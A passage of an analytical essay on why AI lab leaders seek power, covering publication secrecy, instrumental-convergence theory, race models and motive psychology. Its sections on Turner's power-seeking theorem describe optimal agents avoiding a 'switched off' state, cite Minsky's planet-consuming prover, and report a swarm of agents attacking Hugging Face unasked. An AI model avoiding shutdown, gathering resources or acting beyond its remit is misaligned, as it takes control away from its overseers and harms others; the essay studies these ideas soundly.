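Competition with Anthropic influenced what OpenAI worked on. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it turned its model on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. It then spent millions of dollars on computing. Scientists have always competed like this, but now hardly anyone else can take part.

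Other labs also use models that outsiders can't. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google have announced mathematical advances, one of which came from an unreleased research version of a model. OpenAI does offer 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. This is a real benefit, but OpenAI can withdraw it, whereas DeepMind can't withdraw the protein structures already on other people's computers.

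Mathematicians who drafted the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and their field, noticed the same dependence. One of them, Karthik Ganapathy, told UC San Diego there was "a stark imbalance of power" between AI companies and mathematicians. According to The Next Web, the declaration calls for governments to invest in public computing so that mathematicians have an alternative to the companies' private systems. This investment would reduce the imbalance more than free theorems would.

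### Why labs publish less

In Bacon's *New Atlantis*, an unfinished story about an ideal island, the scientists of a research institute called Salomon's House decide which discoveries to publish, swear to keep the others secret, and withhold some even from the state. Frontier labs have moved towards this arrangement over the past decade.

OpenAI said at its founding in 2015 that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. In its 2018 charter, it predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it for fake news and spam. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data, but OpenAI did not release the weights. In its 2023 technical report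 on GPT-4, the company left out the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". In August 2025 it released the weights of some smaller models.

In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and Google's rivals built businesses on it. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Google DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

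Anthropic has given the plainest safety reason for withholding research. In a 2023 statement, it said it generally doesn't publish research on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress, but does publish much of its safety research. For years Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models, but in July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Musk's xAI published the weights of Grok-1 in 2024 and of Grok 2.5 in 2025, when it already had better models.

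Safety and commercial advantage both give a lab reason to keep its weights private. We can't infer from secrecy alone which reason counted for more, but the details sometimes help. A dangerous recipe is usually still dangerous six months later, while a trade secret loses value as rivals catch up, so the delay at Google DeepMind looks more like protection of a lead. Security researchers also delay publication, but they do it to give somebody time to repair a flaw. OpenAI released GPT-2 in full once the feared misuse hadn't appeared, which fits the safety explanation better, though by then GPT-2 was worth less to competitors.

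Secrecy for safety can be right. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, publishing its weights would give that power to strangers, and nobody could recall the copies. But whatever its reasons, the lab that keeps the weights still has power over the people it excludes, who usually can't examine the evidence of danger themselves.

### Knowledge and exclusion

Most of these arguments don't apply to the astronomer. She can know how stars form without controlling anything, and if she publishes, she can't control other people by withholding what she knows. A restricted version of Lewis's thesis does hold. Knowledge gives its holders power over others when they can withhold either the knowledge or the instruments needed to use it. Foucault's argument adds a case in which publishing may not reduce that power much, because a company that studies people through its chatbot keeps its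 influence over them even if it publishes everything it learns.

On this version of the thesis, a lab leader can want to understand intelligence without wanting power over anybody. But unlike the astronomer, he gains power from his research, because the training run that answers his question also produces a tool he can deny to others. He keeps that power, whether or not he wants it, until he publishes the weights or lets somebody else decide who may use them. Publishing has its own dangers, and people disagree about whether open weights would spread power safely. If he does nothing, everyone outside the lab stays excluded, so inaction isn't neutral either.

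## Does a purely scientific goal lead to the pursuit of power anyway?

A leader who wants only to understand intelligence may still have good reasons to seek power, because the research requires chips, staff and money. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described an extreme case in which a machine whose only task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the whole planet, including its people, into computers to work on the proof. The machine would do this to complete its task, without desiring power for its own sake or being hostile to anyone.

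### The instrumental argument

Someone with an ambitious goal of any kind, such as finding out how intelligence works, is more likely to succeed with more money, more computers, better colleagues and fewer people who can stop her. If she sees this and acts sensibly, she will try to get these advantages. If her goal is large enough, having more of them will almost always help, so she will keep trying. Because other people want the same chips and staff, she will get some of hers at their expense.

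The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 applied this reasoning to artificial agents. Bostrom called an instrumental goal "convergent" if achieving it would help agents with many different final goals, in many different situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the usual ones: staying alive, keeping one's final goals unchanged, and acquiring resources, information, a better mind and more options. Power had little explicit role in the two early papers, but Tarsney points out that most of these goals are ways of having more power. A founder who keeps her company solvent, writes its mission into a charter and raises more money than she needs this year is already pursuing several of them.

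### What the theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of the argument mathematically. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states. Each action leads to a new state with a fixed probability, and a reward function gives each state a number for how good it is. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

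Their measure of an agent's power in a state s is roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent gets whatever it does. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get, and E is the average over reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

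Suppose we draw each state's reward at random between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one place forever can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two places to settle in can expect the better of two draws, which averages 2/3, so it has more power. With ten places to choose from, the average is about 0.91. Each additional option increases the agent's power, but by less than the one before.

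Optimal agents tend to go where they have more options. For example, suppose an agent in a corridor must settle for good in one of three rooms, one at the left end and two at the right, each with a different reward. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the rooms, and in four of them the best room is on the right. So even without knowing what the agent wants, we can say that going right is best for most of the things it might want. If the room on the left stands for being switched off and there are a hundred rooms on the right, going right is best in 100 cases out of 101.

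Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this by taking any reward function, shuffling which states get which rewards, and counting the shuffles that favour each choice. In Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost is left with one frozen final screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other situations. An optimal player therefore avoids the ghosts under most reward functions, even if the rewards look nothing like the game's real score.

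The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of a finite world and always acts optimally, and that the agent's larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. It also counts every shuffle equally, although designers try to choose good goals rather than pick them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and they describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

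A more important limit for lab leaders is that the theorem models an agent acting alone, so it covers power to do things, not power over people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would gather resources to the detriment of others, but they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents disempower anybody. The last step of the instrumental argument, from needing resources to taking them at other people's expense, is therefore still a plausible guess.

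Tarsney drops some of the theorem's assumptions and still finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal. But he proves that we can't always rank an agent's options by power unless we know what the agent wants. For example, a professor with few chips can choose her own problems, while a company researcher may have thousands of chips but work on a problem somebody else chose. Which of them has more power depends on what they want to find out. Tarsney argues that this difficulty shrinks for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with that much power. A leader who expects AGI to give its owner control over nearly everything believes he is in this position, but one who thinks of AGI as a useful product is not in it.

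### Why people are different

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis conflates. The first is that power would help with many goals, and the second is that agents who have those goals will pursue power. More money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Predicting catastrophe requires a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Very few people seek that much power, and Thorstad thinks most would find ruling the world rather unappealing.

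Thorstad's argument is about AI, and whether a future AI will have scruples is an open question. People do have scruples, as well as families, hobbies and a limited tolerance for administrative work, all of which can keep them from pursuing power. They also have habits. A biologist who has spent twenty years at a bench doesn't reconsider every morning which career would best help her understand cells, and it may never occur to her to start a company. She also gains nothing from forty thousand computer chips if she can answer her question with forty.

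The agent in the theorem works alone, but a scientist who wants to know how intelligence works can join somebody else's project or just read the results. Those options are not enough for a scientist who wants to be the one who makes the discovery.

Scruples may protect us less than Thorstad's example suggests, however. Unlike robbing a bank, raising ten billion dollars for a laboratory is legal and admired, so a founder can gain a great deal of power through respectable steps without ever doing anything that feels like robbery.

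### The price of an experiment

The instrumental argument would be weak for a science that needed little money or equipment, and for a while AI looked fairly cheap. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that massive computing clusters were less important. By June 2017 he had changed his mind, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal fight with Musk.

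In an update to Musk on 12 June 2017, Sutskever explained that a lab can use computers to run many experiments at once or one big experiment quickly. He attributed 95 per cent of progress to the big experiments. Until recently, a large cluster had not helped with these, so a university could compete with Google, which could run more experiments but not larger ones. Then researchers learned to combine hundreds of processors to run a single experiment a hundred times larger than one machine could handle, in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a competitive lab needed had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. He wanted ten times as many graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation) within two months.

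A month later he told Musk that OpenAI had 600 GPUs and needed 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, but he thought the hardware for AGI could end up costing less than $10 billion. He compared a lab with slow computers to physicists whose particle accelerator is too small for them to learn how the universe works.

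This request is consistent with a purely scientific goal, but in the same email Sutskever also wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He noted that exclusive access to one company's new chip design would put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors, and wrote that with the money, it would have a real chance of setting the conditions under which AGI was created. A lab can run its experiments on fast chips that its competitors also have, so it needs exclusive access only if it also wants to stay ahead of them.

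OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and Sutskever had a reason to stress hardware because he was writing to the man he hoped would help pay for it. He was still right that costs would rise, but he underestimated how much. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the chips and electricity for GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million. They found that such costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend held. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years, fifty times Sutskever's ceiling. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen observed that investment in compute was still intensifying in September 2026, despite the talk of a pause.

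Research on this scale costs more than a scientist can personally pay. DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014, and OpenAI later adopted a for-profit structure. Even a rich parent company may not be enough, because it has to divide its chips among competing projects. In 2017 Sutskever had heard that experiments at Google Brain, Google's other AI group at the time, used up everyone's quotas at DeepMind. A scientist in that position has a reason to want a say in how the computers are shared, as well as access to them.

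The cost of compute explains why somebody has to control a lot of money and equipment, but not why it should be a private founder. Physicists who needed a larger accelerator shared one instead of each founding a company to own one. European governments set up CERN in 1954 and have paid for its machines ever since. Thousands of physicists worked on the experiments that found the Higgs boson there in 2012, and none of them could have kept the accelerator from the others. Nobody expects the Higgs boson to make a profit, but AI founders could find investors who expected one from their work, so they had less need to persuade governments.

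### The safest hands

A leader can also come to seek power because he distrusts everyone else who might get it. If he believes that somebody will soon build AGI, that a great deal depends on who does, and that he would handle it better than his rivals, he has to try to build it first, even if he only wants things to turn out well.

Cowen takes the main theme of Roose's book to be the rivalry between Amodei, Altman and Musk, each of whom believes the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI. Since all three already have plenty of money, Cowen finds it too cynical to explain the race by greed, and he advises us to believe them when they say they are acting altruistically. He still calls them selfish about power, in a sense, because each sees his own power and the good of the world as closely linked. On his account, they worry sincerely about safety but even more about somebody else winning.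 Cowen thinks this is the best model of their behaviour.

Cowen says he uses "power" to mean general capability, and that we needn't imagine anyone planning to coerce people. But a leader who races out of distrust wants to stop his rivals from getting something, and by Dahl's definition stopping them is power over them. A generous funder could satisfy a leader who only needed chips, but she could help one who fears his rivals only if she also refused to fund them.

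Cowen tests any theory of the race by whether it explains what the companies spend on compute, since chips, unlike talk, are expensive. His own theory passes, but so would a theory that the leaders are greedy, or that they are curious in the way Sutskever was, because all three kinds of leader would buy the chips. The spending is good evidence that the race is real, but little evidence of why the leaders are in it.

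A leader's belief that his own lab is the safest is also somewhat suspect. At most one lab can be the safest, so if every leader thinks it is his, nearly all of them are wrong in a way that suits them. They may still be sincere, since most people easily believe flattering things about themselves.

### When every leader reasons this way

Suppose a leader thinks AGI has a 0.8 chance of turning out well if his lab builds it first and a 0.6 chance if a rival does. Entering the race would raise his chance of winning by 0.2. The benefit of entering is then

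0.2 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.04

But another competitor makes every lab hurry. If this lowers the chance of a good outcome by 0.05, whoever wins, it cancels the benefit of his entering, and he should stay out. A little vanity would reverse his decision. If he thinks a win by his own lab has a 0.9 chance of turning out well, rather than 0.8, the benefit rises to 0.06, which exceeds the loss, and he enters. The benefit is also 0.06 if he keeps his own lab at 0.8 but rates his rival slightly lower, at 0.5.

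Now suppose that five leaders already have labs, and that each can either race or take his time. Each gives his own lab 0.8 and the others 0.6, but a lab that races now lowers the chance of a good outcome by only 0.03. If all five do the same thing, each has a one in five chance of winning. A lab that races alone has a 0.4 chance, and one that holds back alone has none. Each leader then estimates the chance of a good outcome like this:

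| | The other four take their time | The other four race |
|---|---|---|
| He takes his time | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| He races | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The top left figure, for example, is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6, and the bottom right is the same sum minus 0.03 for each of the five leaders who race. Each leader does better by 0.01 if he races, whatever the others do. All five therefore race and end up at 0.49, when they would have had 0.64 if none had raced. Nobody in this example wants power for its own sake, yet all of them get a worse result by their own estimates. An outsider who thinks the labs are equally safe also loses 0.15, though it makes no difference to her who wins.

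Leaders who reason like this should want a binding agreement to slow down and should refuse to slow down alone. In September 2026, AI lab leaders were saying something close to this. Amodei called for slower progress, but the limits he proposed depended on coordination across the industry, as Umoh noted in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*. Altman made a similar case to Fortune and suggested that the leading companies were discussing collective action. But a leader who only wanted to win could say the same things if he expected the talks to fail or the agreement to preserve his lead.

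Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a fuller model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has some level of ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival that succeeds safely. At 0 the team doesn't mind at all, and at 1 it considers that loss as bad as a disaster.

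Take two teams that know each other's ability, with one ahead by Δ. The team in front can then afford a safety level of only

s = Δ / e

or 1, if the fraction is larger than that. If it were any more careful, the team behind would prefer to cut its own precautions and win. The leader in the earlier example values a rival's victory at three quarters of his own, since 0.6 is three quarters of 0.8, which makes his enmity roughly 0.25. If both teams feel that way, a lead of 0.2 lets the front team keep its safety at 0.8. With a lead of 0.05, safety falls to 0.2.

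Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and that having more teams can too. They were surprised to find that better information about the teams' capabilities also raises the risk. The teams in their model don't need to want to dominate anyone, because enough distrust leads to the same race.

Their result counts against Cowen's hope that all the labs, including Meta and Google, will roughly tie for first place. In the model, a tie between well-informed rivals is the most dangerous case. Cowen could reply that the model has a finishing line and a single winner, whereas he expects a market in which several companies stay strong. The model also covers only the risk of an accident, and close competition may raise that risk while making it less likely that one leader controls everything.

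### Researchers who left control to others

Few people who are curious about intelligence have tried to run a lab, which suggests that such curiosity doesn't regularly lead people to seek control. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training machines by reward, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that methods which exploit growing computing power keep beating those built on human insight. OpenAI sought billions of dollars on much the same premise, but Sutton remained a professor in Alberta and worked for DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make all the current labs possible, sold a tiny company to Google in 2013 and spent ten years there as a researcher. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, led the work on AlphaFold 2 while working under him.

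Even sincere curiosity therefore can't fully explain why someone runs a frontier lab. Leaders differ from these researchers in some other way. They may trust other people less, like being in charge more, or have been lucky enough to meet a willing investor.

But the researchers who joined also depended on those who led. Jumper's team used chips that DeepMind had because Hassabis and his co-founders had sold the company to Google. A large AI project needs someone who controls money and machines, so the instrumental argument applies to the project but not to most of the people in it. They can do the science without that control if they can accept the decisions of whoever has it.

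Scientists who disagree with their lab have a difficult choice, which Umoh describes in the economist Albert Hirschman's terms as one between "voice", arguing from inside, and "exit". Leaving lets them speak freely, but they lose their access and influence. Hinton, who was 75 and no longer needed Google's computers, left the company in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google.

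Yann LeCun founded Meta's AI laboratory in 2013 and gave up managing it in 2018 to concentrate on science. Meta later put most of its effort into large language models, which he doubts will ever lead to human-level intelligence. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving to start a company where he could continue his research.

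## What can be known about a leader's motives?

LeCun says he would rather do research than manage people, and his career makes this easy to believe. Even at his new company, he is executive chairman and Alexandre LeBrun is chief executive. Few leaders of frontier labs have made choices that are as informative about their motives, so we usually have to start with what they say.

### Honest people misreport their reasons

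An executive may lie about why he does his job, or he may answer honestly and be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed many psychology experiments and argued that people often can't say accurately what caused their own choices and judgements.

In one of these experiments, Philip Zimbardo and colleagues gave volunteers painful electric shocks during a learning task and then asked them to do it again. They told some volunteers that the research was very important, but gave others a feeble reason, roughly that the experimenter was curious. The volunteers given the feeble reason learned faster the second time and their skin reacted less to the shocks, apparently because they had justified agreeing to continue by convincing themselves that the shocks weren't so bad. Yet they didn't describe the shocks as significantly less painful than the other volunteers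 did.

Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had chosen freely tended to move towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as their old one. A founder who has told investors for ten years that his company exists to benefit humanity could come to believe it in the same way, and then sincerely remember having always believed it.

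Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their behaviour by asking themselves what would plausibly make someone act that way, rather than by recalling its cause. They are therefore right only when the real cause is obvious and plausible. Curiosity is a very plausible reason for a scientist to build AI, so on this theory he would probably mention it whether or not it had much influence on him.

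Early critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and a reanalysis of one of their studies found that the participants did have some access to their reasons. More recently, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* that people often know very well how they choose. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each with nine attributes, such as the quality of the kitchen or the plot. Afterwards they said how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these answers with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices, and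 could earn money for accuracy, judged the weights less well than the participant did, which suggests that participants weren't just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

But caring about kitchens is not embarrassing, and the participants answered right after choosing, with a list of possible reasons in front of them. A lab founder has to explain a decision he made many years ago, without a list, and some of the possible reasons would embarrass him.

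*Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* quotes a passage in which Nisbett and Wilson accept that a person knows his own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. A lab leader is therefore a better source on whether he intends to keep control of his company than on why he founded it, though he can still lie about his plans.

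### Believing one's own pitch

The psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers argued in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011) that humans evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A liar may look nervous, has to keep two stories in his head, and can expect anger if somebody finds him out. These problems are smaller for someone who believes his own false story. If this is right, sincerity should reassure us least when people have the most to gain from persuading others. Lab leaders spend much of their time persuading investors, recruits and governments that they could be trusted with AGI.

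Liars may not need the help, however. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined about two hundred sets of results in 2006 and found that people correctly distinguish lies from truth only 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Von Hippel and Trivers replied that most of these experiments involve strangers who tell trivial lies and face no questions. They thought liars are caught more often in ordinary life.

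Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the theory in 2019 in two experiments with 688 people. After participants completed a difficult intellectual task, the researchers told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. These participants became more overconfident in their private estimates of their performance. The researchers also used feedback to raise some people's confidence artificially, and found that the added confidence made them more persuasive. With Egon Tripodi, they later studied international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random. Debaters came to believe more strongly in whichever side they had to defend, though the effect was smaller than in the laboratory.

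This is evidence that people in a leader's position tend to believe their own pitch, and a leader repeats his for years rather than for one afternoon. It doesn't show that any particular leader has deceived himself. His accusers are prone to the same self-deception. A researcher who has moved between OpenAI and Anthropic has reasons of money and pride to believe he chose the better lab, and he has probably explained his choice many times.

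### What a statement and a sacrifice are worth

Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change our minds. Suppose a leader is driven either by science or by control, and we start with even odds. (Real leaders can have both motives, which makes the job harder.) When we learn something new, we multiply the odds by the ratio between how likely it was if he is driven by science and how likely it was if he is driven by control:

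new odds = old odds × P(evidence | science) / P(evidence | control)

Suppose 95 per cent of science-driven leaders would declare a scientific purpose, and 90 per cent of control-driven leaders would too, because it helps them recruit. These numbers are invented, but they can't be far apart, since both kinds of leader can easily make the declaration and benefit from it. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so if we start out 50 per cent confident that a leader is driven by science, hearing the declaration should raise our confidence to only 51 per cent. Now suppose 30 per cent of science-driven leaders would decline a controlling stake in their company, but only 10 per cent of control-driven leaders would. The ratio is 3, so seeing a leader decline should raise our confidence from 50 to 75 per cent.

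| What the leader does | Science-driven leaders who would do it | Control-driven leaders who would do it | Chance that he is science-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declares a scientific purpose | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Declines a controlling stake | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| Accepts a controlling stake | 70% | 90% | 44% |

Accepting the stake counts against him only slightly, because on these figures most science-driven leaders would accept it too. Repeating the declaration adds little evidence in his favour, because a leader who makes the speech once will make it again whatever his motive. Counting ten declarations as ten separate pieces of evidence would wrongly raise the probability that he is driven by science to 63 per cent.

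How strongly declining the stake counts as evidence depends heavily on the assumption that 10 per cent of control-driven leaders would decline it. A control-driven leader with a loyal board, or with staff who would follow them to another company, can decline the shares and still run the company. If 25 per cent of control-driven leaders would do this, our confidence rises only to about 55 per cent.

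### Sacrifices, letters and speeches

Declining a controlling stake is a costly signal, an act that is evidence of a motive because someone without that motive would be less willing to make the sacrifice. Costly signals are the best evidence we are likely to get, since they come closest to the counterfactual test, in which someone can have knowledge without control. The sacrifice has to be relevant to the motive in question, though, so turning down a salary is weak evidence about whether a leader wants control.

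A sacrifice also has to be real to count as evidence of a leader's motives. In 1955 a television interviewer asked Jonas Salk who owned the patent on his polio vaccine, and Salk replied by asking whether one could patent the sun. But lawyers for the foundation that paid for his work had already looked into a patent and concluded that the vaccine wouldn't qualify. Salk may have been sincere, but he gave up much less than his audience supposed.

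Private letters, emails and diaries are useful evidence because people write them close to the decision, before they know how it will look later. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who defended verbal reports against Nisbett and Wilson in 1980, thought that people describe their current thoughts more accurately than they explain themselves afterwards. That is a reason to prefer a diary to a memoir. Private documents can still mislead. Sutskever's emails to Musk might, because Sutskever wanted Musk's money and OpenAI chose which emails to publish. Executives who have been through a lawsuit may also write later emails knowing that a court could read them.

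The psychologist David Winter tried to infer leaders' motives from their speeches, without relying on what they meant to reveal. Using his method, scorers mark every image that expresses a concern with achievement, friendly relations or power, and calculate the rate per thousand words. Forceful action, attempts to persuade or control people, and concern for reputation all count as power imagery. In a 1987 study of American presidents' first inaugural addresses, Winter found that presidents who scored high on power were more likely to take the country into war and that historians tended to rate them as greater. In 1993 he reported that Britain's wars tended to begin when the monarch's speeches to Parliament contained a lot of power imagery and little about friendly relations.

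Trained scorers usually agree with one another, so the method measures something, but it is less clear that it measures the speaker's motives. There have been only a few dozen presidents, many of them used speechwriters, and a president who expects a war has good reason to talk about force even if he dreads it. Winter argued that speeches written by others still reflect the president because presidents choose their writers and approve the text.

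Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind on AI executives. Winter's rules also count unsolicited help as power imagery, so an executive who promised to cure everyone's diseases could score high on power. That may be reasonable, since wanting to see one's discovery used can come close to wanting power, but the score wouldn't separate the two motives. A researcher who tried such a study should use unscripted answers to the same interviewer's questions rather than essays that a communications department has polished.

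### Scientists and founders in general

Studies of large groups can't reveal what one leader wants, but they can help us estimate how likely a motive is before we look at that leader. Many scientists do give up income for science. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern asked postdoctoral biologists about all the job offers they had received, including those they turned down. He compared offers made to the same person because the best scientists tend to get both high pay and a lot of freedom, which hides any trade-off between the two. Employers who let researchers publish and choose their own projects offered roughly 20 to 25 per cent less. Publishing also brings recognition, so some of the biologists may have accepted lower pay more for reputation than for knowledge, but neither motive is a desire to command others.

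Henry Sauermann and Wesley Cohen, in *What Makes Them Tick?* (2010), studied more than 1,700 scientists and engineers with doctorates who worked in companies. They asked whether the importance people said they placed on various features of a job was related to the number of patents they applied for. People who cared a lot about intellectual challenge, independence or money tended to apply for more patents, while those who cared about responsibility or job security tended to apply for fewer. Responsibility is the item closest to a wish to be in charge. People may misreport their motives, and the study shows only a correlation. But if the pattern holds for AI, a gifted researcher who also wants to run a large company is somewhat unusual, and we shouldn't assume that he shares the typical researcher's motives.

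Founders face a different trade-off, between getting rich and staying in charge, according to Noam Wasserman. In a 2008 *Harvard Business Review* article, he reported on 212 American start-ups. Half the founders were no longer chief executive when the company was three years old, and fewer than a quarter led it to a public offering. In a later study of 6,130 start-ups, he found that founders keeping the chief executive's job and founders keeping control of the board were each associated with a valuation 17 to 22 per cent lower.

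Perhaps founders' control made the companies less valuable, or perhaps investors demanded control only of companies they expected to become very valuable. Either way, a founder who refuses to give up his post when doing so would make him richer gives us some evidence about his motives. But Wasserman's choice between wealth and control leaves out curiosity. A founder who wanted only to do research might sell the company because the deal came with a laboratory, or keep control because he feared the buyer would close the laboratory. And Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg each run a company that investors value at more than a trillion dollars, so they have hardly had to choose between wealth and control.

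### What power does to people who get it

Even a correct account of why someone founded a lab may be out of date. The psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed in 2003 that power makes people notice rewards and act on their impulses, while a lack of power makes them watchful and inhibited. In an experiment published that year, Adam Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Joe Magee had students write about a time when they had power over somebody, or somebody had power over them, and then sat them near an annoying fan. Those who had written about having power were more likely to move the fan or turn it off.

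Several well-known findings of this type have failed to replicate. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported, from 42 participants, that standing in an expansive "power pose" raised testosterone and made people take more risks. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues tried it with 200 people, the poses made participants report feeling more powerful but had no effect on hormones or risk-taking. Carney later said she no longer believed in the effect. Many Labs 3, a large replication project published in 2016, retested an experiment in which remembering having power had made people worse at seeing another person's point of view, and found no such effect. Approach theory is broader than these experiments and could still be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looked fifteen years ago.

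Katherine DeCelles and colleagues argued in 2012 that power brings out existing differences between people. They measured the moral identity of 102 students, meaning how central being moral was to their sense of themselves. They had the students write about either having power or an ordinary day, and let them take between 0 and 10 points from a shared pool. More points meant a better chance in a lottery, but the pool would run out if everyone took too many. After writing about an ordinary day, students took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. After writing about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5. A survey of working adults had similar results.

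Asking people to remember having power for ten minutes is a poor test of whether power makes good people better. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues reported two experiments, with 478 and 240 participants, in which they made some people leaders who could divide real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more ways to enforce their will more often enriched themselves at the group's expense. Honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from being corrupted as the game went on.

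Because these experimenters assigned power at random, they could test whether it corrupts people. Outside the laboratory, most people in power wanted it, so their behaviour may instead reflect the kind of person who wants power. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang had 662 students in Bangalore roll dice in private and paid them according to the scores they reported. Students who reported suspiciously high scores were more likely to want a government job. In Denmark, where officials have few chances to take bribes, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found that the more honest students preferred public service.

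If people choose jobs for what they expect to gain, the date a leader started working on AI is evidence about their motives. In 2010 AGI was an unfashionable subject that offered neither money nor influence, so a person who took it up was probably curious or worried. Anyone who seeks the top job at a frontier lab now knows how much power comes with it. The early founders therefore seem less likely to have entered the field for power, but they have also had more time to be corrupted.

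It is hard to say how far any of this applies to the leaders of AI labs. A student who takes one more lottery point than his neighbour is in a very different position from an executive who has run a company for ten years. Journalists, regulators and thousands of employees watch the executive, which may restrain him, but he also has flatterers and far more to gain. The founders Wasserman studied are more like him, though very few of them thought they were building the most important technology in history. Only a handful of people have led a frontier lab, too few for statistical analysis. We should take seriously the possibility that power has changed any of them, but nobody can quantify it.

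### The calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, several lab leaders who had raced one another for years said that AI was moving too fast. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his public warning. Four days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. According to Business Standard, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward". Zuckerberg disagreed, according to Cyprus Mail, and argued that each lab should set its own pace, since legal liability already gives it a strong reason to prevent harm.

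If the leaders were sincere, they were frightened by new evidence and said so. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he feels the harm of delay personally. He also explained that he had rejected a pause in 2023 because he thought researchers would have learned little about dangerous AI from studying the weak models of that time. His concern with AI risk goes back to at least 2016, long before he had shares to sell. In July, Hassabis had proposed a body to test frontier models and possibly coordinate a slowdown.

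In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain from their warnings. Experts said the companies seemed to be seeking public favour before the midterm elections and their public share offerings, and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. In a longer version in The Tribune, the analyst Harrison Rolfes said the biggest labs were using safety to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as military uses of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was being reckless, feared the talk would use up the public's willingness to act without achieving anything.

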